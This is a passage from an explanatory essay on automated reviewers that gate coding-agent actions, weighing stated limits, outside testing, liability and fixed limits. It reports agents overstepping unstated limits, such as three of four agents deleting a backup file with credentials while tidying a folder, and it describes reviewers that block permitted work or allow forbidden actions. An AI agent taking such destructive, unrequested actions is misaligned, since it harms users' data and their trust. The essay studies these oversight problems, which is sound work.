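None of the reviewers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because its testers saw clearly dangerous commands, whereas these actions were wrong only because they crossed limits the user had not mentioned. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer, human or automated, could have known them without asking or guessing.

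When the user writes no rules and answers few prompts, the reviewer has to guess what they want, and can block useful work by being too cautious or allow too much by being too generous. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list what is off-limits. In its example, a user asks four agents to tidy a folder, and three delete an old backup file containing credentials.

Stating the limits helped a great deal. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying, for instance, that the agent could delete only the user's files. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, they allowed between 8% and 26% of the forbidden ones and blocked 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents restarted the tasks with these limits, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

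Written rules look far better in these results than in Yan's experiment. But Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, so each one covered exactly what could go wrong, while Yan's participants had to write theirs without knowing what the agent would try. Thinking of the right limit may be the hard part, and an agent could help by asking one question before it starts, such as whether to delete only the user's files or the whole team's.

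Users might also object that the company selling the agent makes the choice. It now sets the default, supplies the reviewer and publishes most of the evidence for automated review, and it benefits when agents do more work without stopping. Anthropic says that business customers in auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though keener users may be more likely to adopt it. The old default was also the company's choice, and it drove some people to switch off every check, but a person who never opens the settings still hasn't chosen automated review.

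Automated review protects both habituated and resigned users because it works even when they have stopped paying attention or given up hope of control. But it does less to give resigned users the control they wanted. If they doubt that an AI company will respect their wishes, they have little reason to feel more in control when the same company decides what those wishes are. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that automated reviewers offered users little transparency or control.

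### Rules that no click can waive

Collective rules don't require each user to be attentive, well informed or hopeful. They can also protect people who never see a prompt, such as a friend whose email an agent forwards. The three relevant kinds are outside testing, liability and fixed limits.

Outside testing matters because whoever designs a test decides what it can reveal. Anthropic tested clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues tested ordinary commands run in the wrong place, and a buyer would need both results. Regulators could require such tests before a company makes automated review the default. But results go out of date quickly. By the time Anthropic published its comparison with OpenAI's automated reviewer, OpenAI had released a new version.

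Liability would give companies or users a reason to prevent harm while leaving the method to them. If the developer whose unread prompts cause clients $100 of expected harm a day had to pay for that harm, a check that stops 89% of it would be worth up to $89 a day to the developer. Reading every prompt, with a 14% catch rate, still wouldn't be worth $50. The developer would then have good reason to buy the better check or give the agent less access.

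It is less clear who should pay for an agent's mistakes. Its maker can improve the reviewer, but the user decides which accounts the agent can reach. Users would have less reason to be careful if the maker always paid, but making them pay every time would charge them for faults they can't inspect. A single mistake may also involve a model, another company's software and a vague request. Insurers are only beginning to work out how to price such failures.

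Fixed limits go further by ruling out some actions. Anthropic designed auto mode's reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party. But users can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so this limit slows a determined user without stopping them. If a bank refused large transfers from any agent, that limit would be harder to get around because it would not depend on the agent's settings.

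AI safety researchers broadly agree that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, which supports stronger incentives to use them. There is less agreement on which limits should apply to everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that agents may send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would obstruct a traveller who uses a specialist booking service, and it would be too permissive for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details. Letting people set stricter rules of their own would help the second person but not the traveller.
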